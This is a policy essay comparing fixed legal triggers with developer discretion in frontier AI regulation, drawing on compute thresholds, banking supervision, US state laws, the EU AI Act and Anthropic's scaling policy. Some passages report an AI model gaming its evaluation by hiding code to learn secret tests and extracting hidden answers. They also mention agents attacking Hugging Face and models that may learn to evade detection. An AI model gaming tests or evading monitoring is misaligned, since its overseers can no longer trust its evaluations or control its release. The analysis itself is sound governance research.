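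Their advice rests on stated assumptions, most of which an advocate of discretion would accept. They assume, for instance, that the risks are changing fast, that many safety practices are still at an early stage, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. But they also assume that developers' incentives are out of line with the public interest, which is a good reason to want close oversight from the start. Someone who rejected only that assumption could leave the decisions to developers, but it is hard to reject when a pause could cost a developer billions of dollars.

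### When the measure stops tracking the danger

Lawmakers often can't measure what they care about, so they write a rule about a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes with it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls it "governance misspecification" when the proxy fails. The rule can then be overinclusive (it catches harmless conduct), underinclusive (it misses dangerous conduct), or both.

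People bound by a rule may look for gaps in it. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then planned missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit. The treaty did not forbid them because they were never technically in orbit, even though they could evade America's early-warning system. The Soviet Union did not agree to a ban that covered them until 1979.

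A law can also cover far more than its drafters intended. In 2011 Nevada passed America's first law on driverless cars, but its definition of them was so broad that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

The closest precedent for AI is a US export control based on computing power. In 1991 the government restricted exports of "supercomputers", defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers available abroad kept getting faster, so officials raised the figure to 1,500 million in 1994, to 7,000 million in 1996, and then three times in 2000, reaching 85,000 million. By then people could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold for a single machine could work. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*,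 the government kept the measure until 2006, although for nearly seven years it had borne no significant relation to the purpose of the controls.

Current AI laws use a similar proxy, the number of computing operations used to train a model. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* explains that the EU's AI Act applies extra scrutiny at 10²⁵ operations, and that the Biden administration's executive order required reports on general-purpose models above 10²⁶, the figure New York's law now uses. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained on biological data, so its drafters evidently knew that the same amount of computation can carry very different risks.

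Two trends undermine any fixed compute threshold. Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. If, for illustration, the amount needed halved every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and fall below even the EU's threshold during the fourth. Computing power is also getting cheaper, so more developers can afford to train models above the threshold, including models that are no longer near the frontier. The cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy, for instance, fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

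Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training computation does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere is an AI developer with an interest in lighter rules, but the point is sound, and defenders of the thresholds largely accept it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) claims only that computation is currently the most suitable measure for picking out models that deserve further scrutiny, because it is quantifiable and correlates with capability and risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) adds that a threshold should not be an end in itself and needs a mechanism for updating it.

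Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using computation as a first filter to select models for evaluation. The results would then determine whether a developer may deploy them. This would solve most of the problem of overinclusion, because a harmless model above the threshold would only have to take some tests. But nobody would have to test a dangerous model below the threshold, and the whole system would depend on the evaluations.

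### One model, three measurements

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model runs for ten hours.

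The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. On another task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR decided to score these attempts.

The measurements show how a law forbidding the release of any model with a horizon above 40 hours would have worked, though no such law exists.

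| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Release allowed |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Release forbidden |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Release forbidden |

A legislature could get a single answer by writing the scoring method into the law, but every method has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so the limit would be loosest for the models that cheat most. If cheating counts as success, the limit might stop a model that is unusually good only at finding bugs in tests. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also believes that the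 wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which would give a developer a way to influence the model's score.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it could still draw on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Based on that evidence, it did not believe that the model was far beyond the state of the art in software and research or could fully automate AI research. This is a strong example for advocates of discretion, because expert judgement produced an answer when the fixed test could not.

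METR's comments on misbehaviour strengthen the case for relying on the developer's judgement. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to evade detection. A rule that treated fewer detected incidents as proof of safety would classify those models as safe despite this concern.

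However, METR's judgement relied heavily on the company it was examining. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and information about internal incidents, and METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that their review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR showed good judgement in this case, but as an outsider it had no power to stop the release.

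### Fixed triggers for bank supervisors

American banking has long been a test of fixed triggers. In the 1980s, failures of banks and savings institutions cost the federal deposit insurance funds more than $125bn, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Bank supervisors at the time had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with troubled banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision*, published in 1991, found that this combination often left the banks' problems unresolved. In 37 of the 72 cases it studied, supervisors should have used stronger measures. Some of those banks knew what was wrong and had not corrected it, and others had repeatedly violated regulations. Banks typically improved when supervisors took their most aggressive actions.

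Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which is triggered by the level of a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses. As capital falls, supervisors must increase their scrutiny with enforcement orders and other measures, so that the bank either recovers or closes before its losses multiply. The same law required standards based on other signs of a bank's soundness.

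The system did badly in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures since then, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60bn, and concluded that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses. American Banker's *GAO*, a news story about the study, reports that among banks that failed, going through the process did little to reduce losses.

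The main fault was using capital as the trigger. A bank's capital falls only after the bank has recognised its losses, so much of the damage has already happened by the time the ratio reaches the set level. GAO had called capital a lagging indicator in 1991, but Congress still based the automatic part of the system on it. The 2011 study found that other indicators gave earlier warning. Supervisors had noticed the deterioration early, but their responses were inconsistent.

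The comparison covers only failed banks, so it leaves out any bank that forced action rescued and can't show how many failures the system prevented. It does show that a mandatory response can come too late to help when it depends on a late signal.

Discretion did no better in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed at an estimated cost of $22.5bn. According to Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in '23* (2024), GAO found that regulators had identified concerns over the previous five years but did not escalate their response in time. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO called on the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to fix weaknesses in how they escalate such concerns. The regulators could have acted earlier, but no trigger required them to.

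Banking therefore gives critics good evidence against badly chosen triggers but much weaker evidence for relying on judgement. Neither episode tested a mandatory response to an early warning, which might have worked best. The parallel with AI is also imperfect, because the 1991 law restricted the discretion of public officials, who had less to gain from delay than a developer has from a release. AI triggers may give earlier warning, because a developer can test a model's capabilities before releasing it. But banks' capital ratios rest on established accounting rules, and there is no comparable standard for measuring a model's time horizon.

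### Limits that allow for error

Advocates of binding limits can answer many of these objections by changing the limits, for example by reserving fixed ones for decisions that nobody can undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and no order will get them back. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Developers could then use their judgement about releases through their own servers, where they have a chance to correct a mistake.

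A reversible decision can have irreversible results. OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it could not undo the attack. The limit would therefore have to cover every decision whose worst plausible result is permanent. Identifying those decisions takes some of the foresight that critics think lawmakers lack.

A trigger can also allow for bad measurement by being conservative, meaning that it takes effect while the evidence is still in doubt. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing it if it is, and D the cost of delay. On average, a delay that prevents the harm is worthwhile if

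**p × H > D, or equivalently p > D / H**

If the delay would cost $2bn and the harm $200bn (both figures are invented), the limit should apply whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%. A conservative version of the 40-hour limit might use the highest of METR's three readings and hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until better tests settled the question. Because cheating would raise that reading, a developer that wanted to release its model would also have a reason to train the cheating out of it, or at least to help evaluators build tests the model could not cheat.

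The limit would cause many false alarms. Of the models that only just exceed a 1% chance of danger, about 99 in 100 would be harmless, and each delay would cost $2bn and might give rivals not bound by the limit more time. METR's overall judgement suggests that stopping GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have been a false alarm too. After several false alarms, a legislature might well weaken or abandon the limit.

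Regulators can deal with outdated rules by revising them on a schedule. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends frequent reviews of whether a rule still serves its purpose, powers for agencies to update it quickly, and a statement of that purpose in the text, so that courts can interpret a compute threshold accordingly. But according to the article, US agencies often treat existing reviews as a formality, and there is little evidence either way on whether purpose statements work. Ordinary federal rulemaking also involves a lengthy public consultation followed by a 30-day wait, although agencies can sometimes shorten the process.

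US export controls on AI chips left a gap open for a year, even though the government could update them quickly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia modified its leading chips to stay within the rules and sold them lawfully until the department closed the gap in October 2023. The new rule took effect less than a week after its announcement, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised to control any future redesign "the very next day".

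Frequent updating also won't fix a measure that has stopped working altogether. Officials repeatedly raised the supercomputer threshold when they needed a different measure. A rule that is easy to update is also easy to weaken, which brings back the problem of time inconsistency. Giving someone other than the developer the power to revise the rule helps. ARI's proposal to forbid any revision that reduces the public's margin of safety would help more, provided regulators could measure that margin.

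Emergency powers, such as the 72-hour orders in ARI's plan, cover dangers that no one anticipated when setting the triggers. Such orders could keep up with the fast-moving events that worry Bostrom. A similar power could let a regulator suspend a trigger that had plainly failed, such as a time-horizon limit based on a test that models had learned to cheat.

Such emergency powers still depend on the judgement of the official who holds them, and Bostrom's warning about the values and competence of people in key posts applies to that official as much as to a chief executive. But the official would have to defend an order in court within days to keep it in force, while a chief executive can usually start a training run without defending the decision to anyone outside the company.

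## The case that current rules shape procedure and not outcomes

The dispute over binding limits is mostly about limits that nobody has enacted. American laws for frontier developers rely on procedural duties. Critics, many of whom want stricter laws, object that a developer could faithfully perform all of these duties and still release a dangerous model. The wording of the state laws largely supports this criticism, which applies less well to European law.

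### Who writes the safety standard

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. The act itself does not set capability thresholds or specify how much mitigation is enough.

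A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. An honest summary would satisfy this duty even if the assessment found a grave danger.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1bn of damage. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which apparently injured nobody, would probably have been reportable only under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and includes other deception only if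 it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have made the initial decision about whether the attack met these conditions.

The duty to comply with the framework has more force. If a developer promises not to release a certain kind of model without a particular safeguard, the promise becomes a legal limit, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty for breaking it. But the developer can change the promise at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. As the act is written, a developer could drop a commitment, release the model the next day and publish the revised framework four weeks later. A court might hold the developer to the published version until then, but the act doesn't require advance notice of changes.

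New York originally went much further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required appropriate safeguards against such a risk and let the Attorney General seek an injunction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the ban first among the bill's differences from California's law.

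That ban no longer exists. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled closely on California's law. The new article drops the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the express power to seek an injunction.

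The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broader than the original in some respects. It lowers the threshold for a catastrophic risk from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and it adds models that escape their developer's control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amended act also drops a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The new office that administers the act can make rules to implement it and may consider requiring further reports and publications. But the act does not require the office to decide how safe a model must be.

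The amendment did add one prohibition on release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement giving its names, addresses, owners and contact people, and has paid its share of the office's costs. These conditions are the same for harmless and dangerous models, so a developer that meets them can release a model that its own tests found dangerous, if its framework permits that.

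Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which passed 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). It is the third state law built on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The audit and framework requirements both start in 2028.

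Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls. The developer writes the framework, so the auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its own promises. The developer must publish a redacted version of an unfavorable report, but the National Law Review's list of punishable violations does not include releasing a dangerous model.

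### The European exception

The European Union's AI Act is stricter on paper. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm that spreads widely. Their developers must evaluate them, report serious incidents, keep them adequately secure, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The duty to mitigate concerns results as well as process. A developer that tested thoroughly and reported honestly but left a grave risk unmitigated would struggle to show that it had complied.

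Developers can meet these duties by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it complies in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories define risk tiers in advance, state which they would accept, and commit to going ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model.

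The code therefore includes an outcome limit, but the developer proposes where to set it. The AI Office can disagree. If it has serious concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to mitigate the risk under Article 93, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer for refusing. Those powers took effect in August 2026. The Act does not require approval before release, so the Commission would usually be acting on a model already in use.

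| Law | Who writes the standard | What the developer must do | Is a dangerous release forbidden? | Who can block one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | Follow and publish a framework, summarise risk assessments, report incidents | Only if the developer's own framework forbids it | The act gives nobody this power |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | The developer, subject to a legal test of reasonableness | Use appropriate safeguards, publish a safety protocol, report incidents | Yes, at unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court, at the Attorney General's request |
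| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | Much as in California, and file a disclosure statement | Only if the developer's own framework forbids it | The act gives nobody this power |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Much as in New York, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Only if the developer's own framework forbids it | No such power among its main provisions |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, under general duties in the Act and more detailed ones in the code | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report incidents | Signatories promise not to proceed if risks are unacceptable | The Commission, usually after release |

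Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims that no existing law requires safety practices to be adequate, which is true of the three states. It was less true in late 2025, when ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) presented New York's bill as the better model because it required reasonable protections and banned unreasonably risky releases. After the 2026 amendment, the bill was no longer a counterexample. The claim isn't true of Europe, where the Act requires mitigation, although nobody has yet settled how much is enough.

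Americans for Responsible Innovation also claims that a developer could satisfy California's law while admitting in its framework that it does essentially nothing about these risks. That is probably an overstatement, because the statute defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a court could well find that a document with no commitments doesn't qualify. But a framework with one weak measure under each heading would be much harder to challenge.

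### Symbolic and cosmetic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar pattern in American employment law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she studied how 346 organisations responded to civil rights laws that prohibited discrimination but left its meaning vague and had weak enforcement. Employers created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which showed respect for the law but left managers free to make many hiring and promotion decisions much as before. Edelman called such structures symbolic, but she did not think they were always empty, since the offices' staff sometimes pushed for real change.

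The structures then influenced the law, so employers in effect helped to define compliance. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat an employer's grievance procedure or written policy as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether it worked.

AI law could develop the same way. California's act requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and that industry is a handful of companies. If they all adopted the same weak test for biological risk, auditors and courts might come to treat it as accepted practice and judge each company by it.

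American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an internal compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct, and argued that many are window dressing. If she is right, the law leads companies to spend money on programmes that do not work, and weakens deterrence by reducing their liability.

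The second problem is less serious under the state AI laws, because they do not offer that bargain. California's act adds to a developer's other legal duties without removing any, so a victim's lawyer can still argue that a framework was careless. But the duty to comply creates another bad incentive, because a developer takes on more legal risk when its promises are more precise and demanding. A developer that promises an outside test before every release breaks the law if it skips one, while a rival that promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate" can skip every test and still comply.

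### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the duty to comply came weeks after California's law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated at launch as "High" for cyberattack capability, the level below "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said this was a precaution.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release violated the framework and therefore SB 53. It read the framework as requiring special safeguards against misalignment for a model rated High for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had released the model without them. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

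OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, Fortune reported that month. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyberattack capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

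The Midas Project contested both parts of that defence, OpenAI's reading of the clause and its evidence about autonomy. It argued that if the clause was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led a prominent benchmark of how long a task AI systems can complete alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also rejected OpenAI's reading, saying the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

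The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It did not say publicly which reading it thought was right.

OpenAI may well have been sincere about what it intended the clause to mean. But it wrote the rule, interpreted it, and measured whether the trigger had been met, and it published its interpretation along with the model. It could also have avoided the dispute by rewriting the clause the day before the release. Releasing the same model would then have complied with the framework, so a ruling either way would provide very little evidence about whether the model was safe to release.

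Defenders of the law can point out that before 2026 there would have been no legal breach to allege. Because OpenAI had to publish its rules and follow them, outsiders could compare its conduct with those rules and make the company explain itself in public. The law gave them no further recourse, since only the Attorney General can sue over such a breach.

### An evaluator that could not stop a release

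A federal law could keep the same weakness while appearing much stricter. OpenAI published a blueprint for such a law in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined it clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The blueprint would require every frontier model to be tested before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for evaluating AI models, would run the tests, but it could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without its results.

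As Khan notes, the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. If CAISI could properly test four models in a quarter and developers submitted seven (the numbers are invented), developers would release three without a finished evaluation, and they could release the other four whatever CAISI found. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release.

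The blueprint relies heavily on the term "severe risk" without defining it. Its yearly audits would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, but not whether the developer's public reports were complete or their redactions justified. Khan recommends that developers also file an unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over what they may withhold.

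She worries most about timing. The blueprint would override state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that in a sentence, but the tests and auditors the blueprint depends on would take years to develop. If Congress overrode the state laws first, the state duties would disappear before the federal ones worked. Even someone who thinks SB 53 does little should prefer it to that gap.

### Trust but verify

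The best-developed defence of the state laws is that they were not meant to settle how safe a model must be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for proof may act only after the harm has occurred. SB 53 relies on developers to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

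This is a good reason to start with process duties. A legislature that wrote a release threshold into law in 2025 would have been guessing, and METR's three incompatible measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol show how badly that guess could have turned out.

California's version provides little verification, however. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries of risks from internal use, and the act protects employees who report dangers. But the act doesn't give the office power to inspect a developer or test a model. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined incident data. This may show legislators a trend, but it won't let outside researchers check what a particular company did. Illinois's audits will add real verification, but only from 2028.

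Singer and colleagues accept that California should go further than SB 53. They want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Much depends on choices the state is still making, such as how detailed a framework has to be. They disclose that one co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the state report that first proposed the approach and now works at Anthropic, and that another now works at the California office that receives the incident reports.

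In an earlier Carnegie paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give a different reason to regulate what companies do. They argue that rules tied to a model's properties will keep missing models they are meant to cover. OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini in September 2024, just before California's governor vetoed a stricter bill based on training computation. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used too little computation for the bill to cover it. A law triggered by a company's yearly spending on AI research would have applied to OpenAI whatever model it released.

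Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than from its model. A developer may, for example, fail to protect its research secrets or to notice an insider sabotaging its safety systems. Dangerous properties of models are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Rules about how a company trains, monitors and secures its models can apply at that stage, whereas a test before release comes too late.

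But a regulator, rather than the developer, could set the procedure. It could require particular tests during training, specify how to run them, and order the company to stop if it skipped them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach is compatible with requirements ranging from light to stringent, and they do not choose between them. Their argument therefore supports regulating companies, as California partly does through its revenue threshold, but it doesn't support letting the company set the standard.

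### What happened when factories had to plan

Researchers call laws like these management-based regulation. The state requires a company to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them, but does not prescribe the method or the result. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that this approach suits industries where companies differ widely and regulators find it hard to measure the outcome they want. Frontier AI fits that description closely.

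The best evidence that such laws can work comes from rules on factory pollution. During the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring manufacturing plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and draw up plans for reducing it. The laws did not limit how much a plant could release, and plants generally did not have to carry out their plans.

The economist Lori Bennear tested that prediction in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Using records for just over 31,000 plants, she compared changes in toxic releases in states that adopted planning laws with changes elsewhere. This removes the effect of national trends, such as cleaner technology. Plants subject to the laws cut their releases by about 30% more than she would have expected without the laws, and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

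For example, suppose plants in both groups released 100,000 pounds a year at first, and those without a planning law cut their releases to 80,000. With a 30% effect, plants with a law would release 30% less than that, or 56,000.

Bennear could detect the effect for only about six years after a state adopted its law, perhaps because plants had by then made the easy improvements. The plants also supplied the figures themselves, and they had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount. In later work, Bennear showed that a plant that drops below this threshold can appear to have eliminated releases that it has merely stopped reporting. The states that passed planning laws may also have differed from the others in ways that the comparison did not account for.

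Still, the study seriously undermines the view that a plan written by the company itself must be useless. Research on Edelman's own subject supports the same conclusion. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Employers that made particular people responsible for diversity saw the broadest gains in the share of women and Black people in management, while diversity training did little. This suggests that Illinois was right to make auditors assess whether a developer has given named senior staff real authority over safety.

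The pollution laws had advantages that AI laws lack. A plant that wastes less of a chemical saves money on materials and disposal, so many plans probably paid for themselves, whereas pausing a frontier model can cost a developer billions. Plants also reported their releases in pounds every year to a public national inventory, so neighbours, journalists and investors could compare them. AI developers choose many of their own tests, and there is no common unit for measuring how much danger a model adds.

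Bennear also measured releases that happened routinely, and a plant that cut them by 30% did some good even if it still polluted heavily. AI safety laws mainly concern events that may never have happened before, and a developer could improve its ordinary practice considerably without changing the one decision that leads to a catastrophe. If process duties cut a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe by the same proportion, which no study has shown, the chance would fall to 0.7%. Distinguishing those two figures by counting catastrophes would take thousands of years, so regulators would have to judge the laws by more immediate evidence, such as how often a bad test result leads a developer to delay or change a release.

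## How developers have treated limits they could change themselves

Frontier developers made public safety promises for more than two years before California's law required any of them to keep one. How they treated those promises, and how they responded when something went wrong in 2026, is the best available evidence of how they behave when nobody outside can hold them to a limit. Developers abandoned some promises and also showed real restraint, sometimes within the same company.

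### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward people who reported flaws. The White House set no penalty for breaking these promises and no procedure for checking whether companies kept them.

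In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team settled disagreements. On average, a company met 52% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

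The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which matters because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored nothing. (One passage in the full paper gives 22.9%, but that can't be right, since only five companies scored at all and none got more than two of the three points.)

The companies did better on promises that required little sacrifice. All 16 published what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, had shown that their trust and safety teams had real authority.

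The scoring covers only what the companies chose to publish, a weakness Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything. A company could protect its weights very well, not disclose how, and score zero. Other scores are too high. Eight companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, and without those points the average would fall to about 49%.

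The average also mixes frontier developers with companies that largely don't develop models, for which some of the commitments made little sense. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, and very little about the security of their model weights. This doesn't show that the companies broke the rest of their promises. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so some of the points may be for things they would have done anyway.

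### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a better test than the vague White House commitments because its early versions had both a trigger and a consequence. The first version, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced safety.

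Version 2.0 kept that commitment in October 2024 but changed how Anthropic would decide whether it applied. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the revisions. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was safely below each threshold. It raised the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six. It also turned a threshold for models that can copy and sustain themselves into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but no longer automatically require stricter safeguards. Anthropic alone decided on all these changes, although it gave a sensible reason for each, and the new burden of proof may even have been stricter than the old tests.

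The policy did affect what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It was unsure whether its models had crossed the relevant threshold, but acted as though they had. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these safeguards, and says it could introduce them on its own at reasonable cost.

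Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider it would no longer keep its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models.

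Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. The first applies if it has, or is about to have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second applies if every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds. It has dropped its promise to delay in a close race against careless competitors, where the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest.

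Anthropic's explanation starts with the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models had started to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that the federal government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness, and that no single company could provide some of the protections future models might need. A report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

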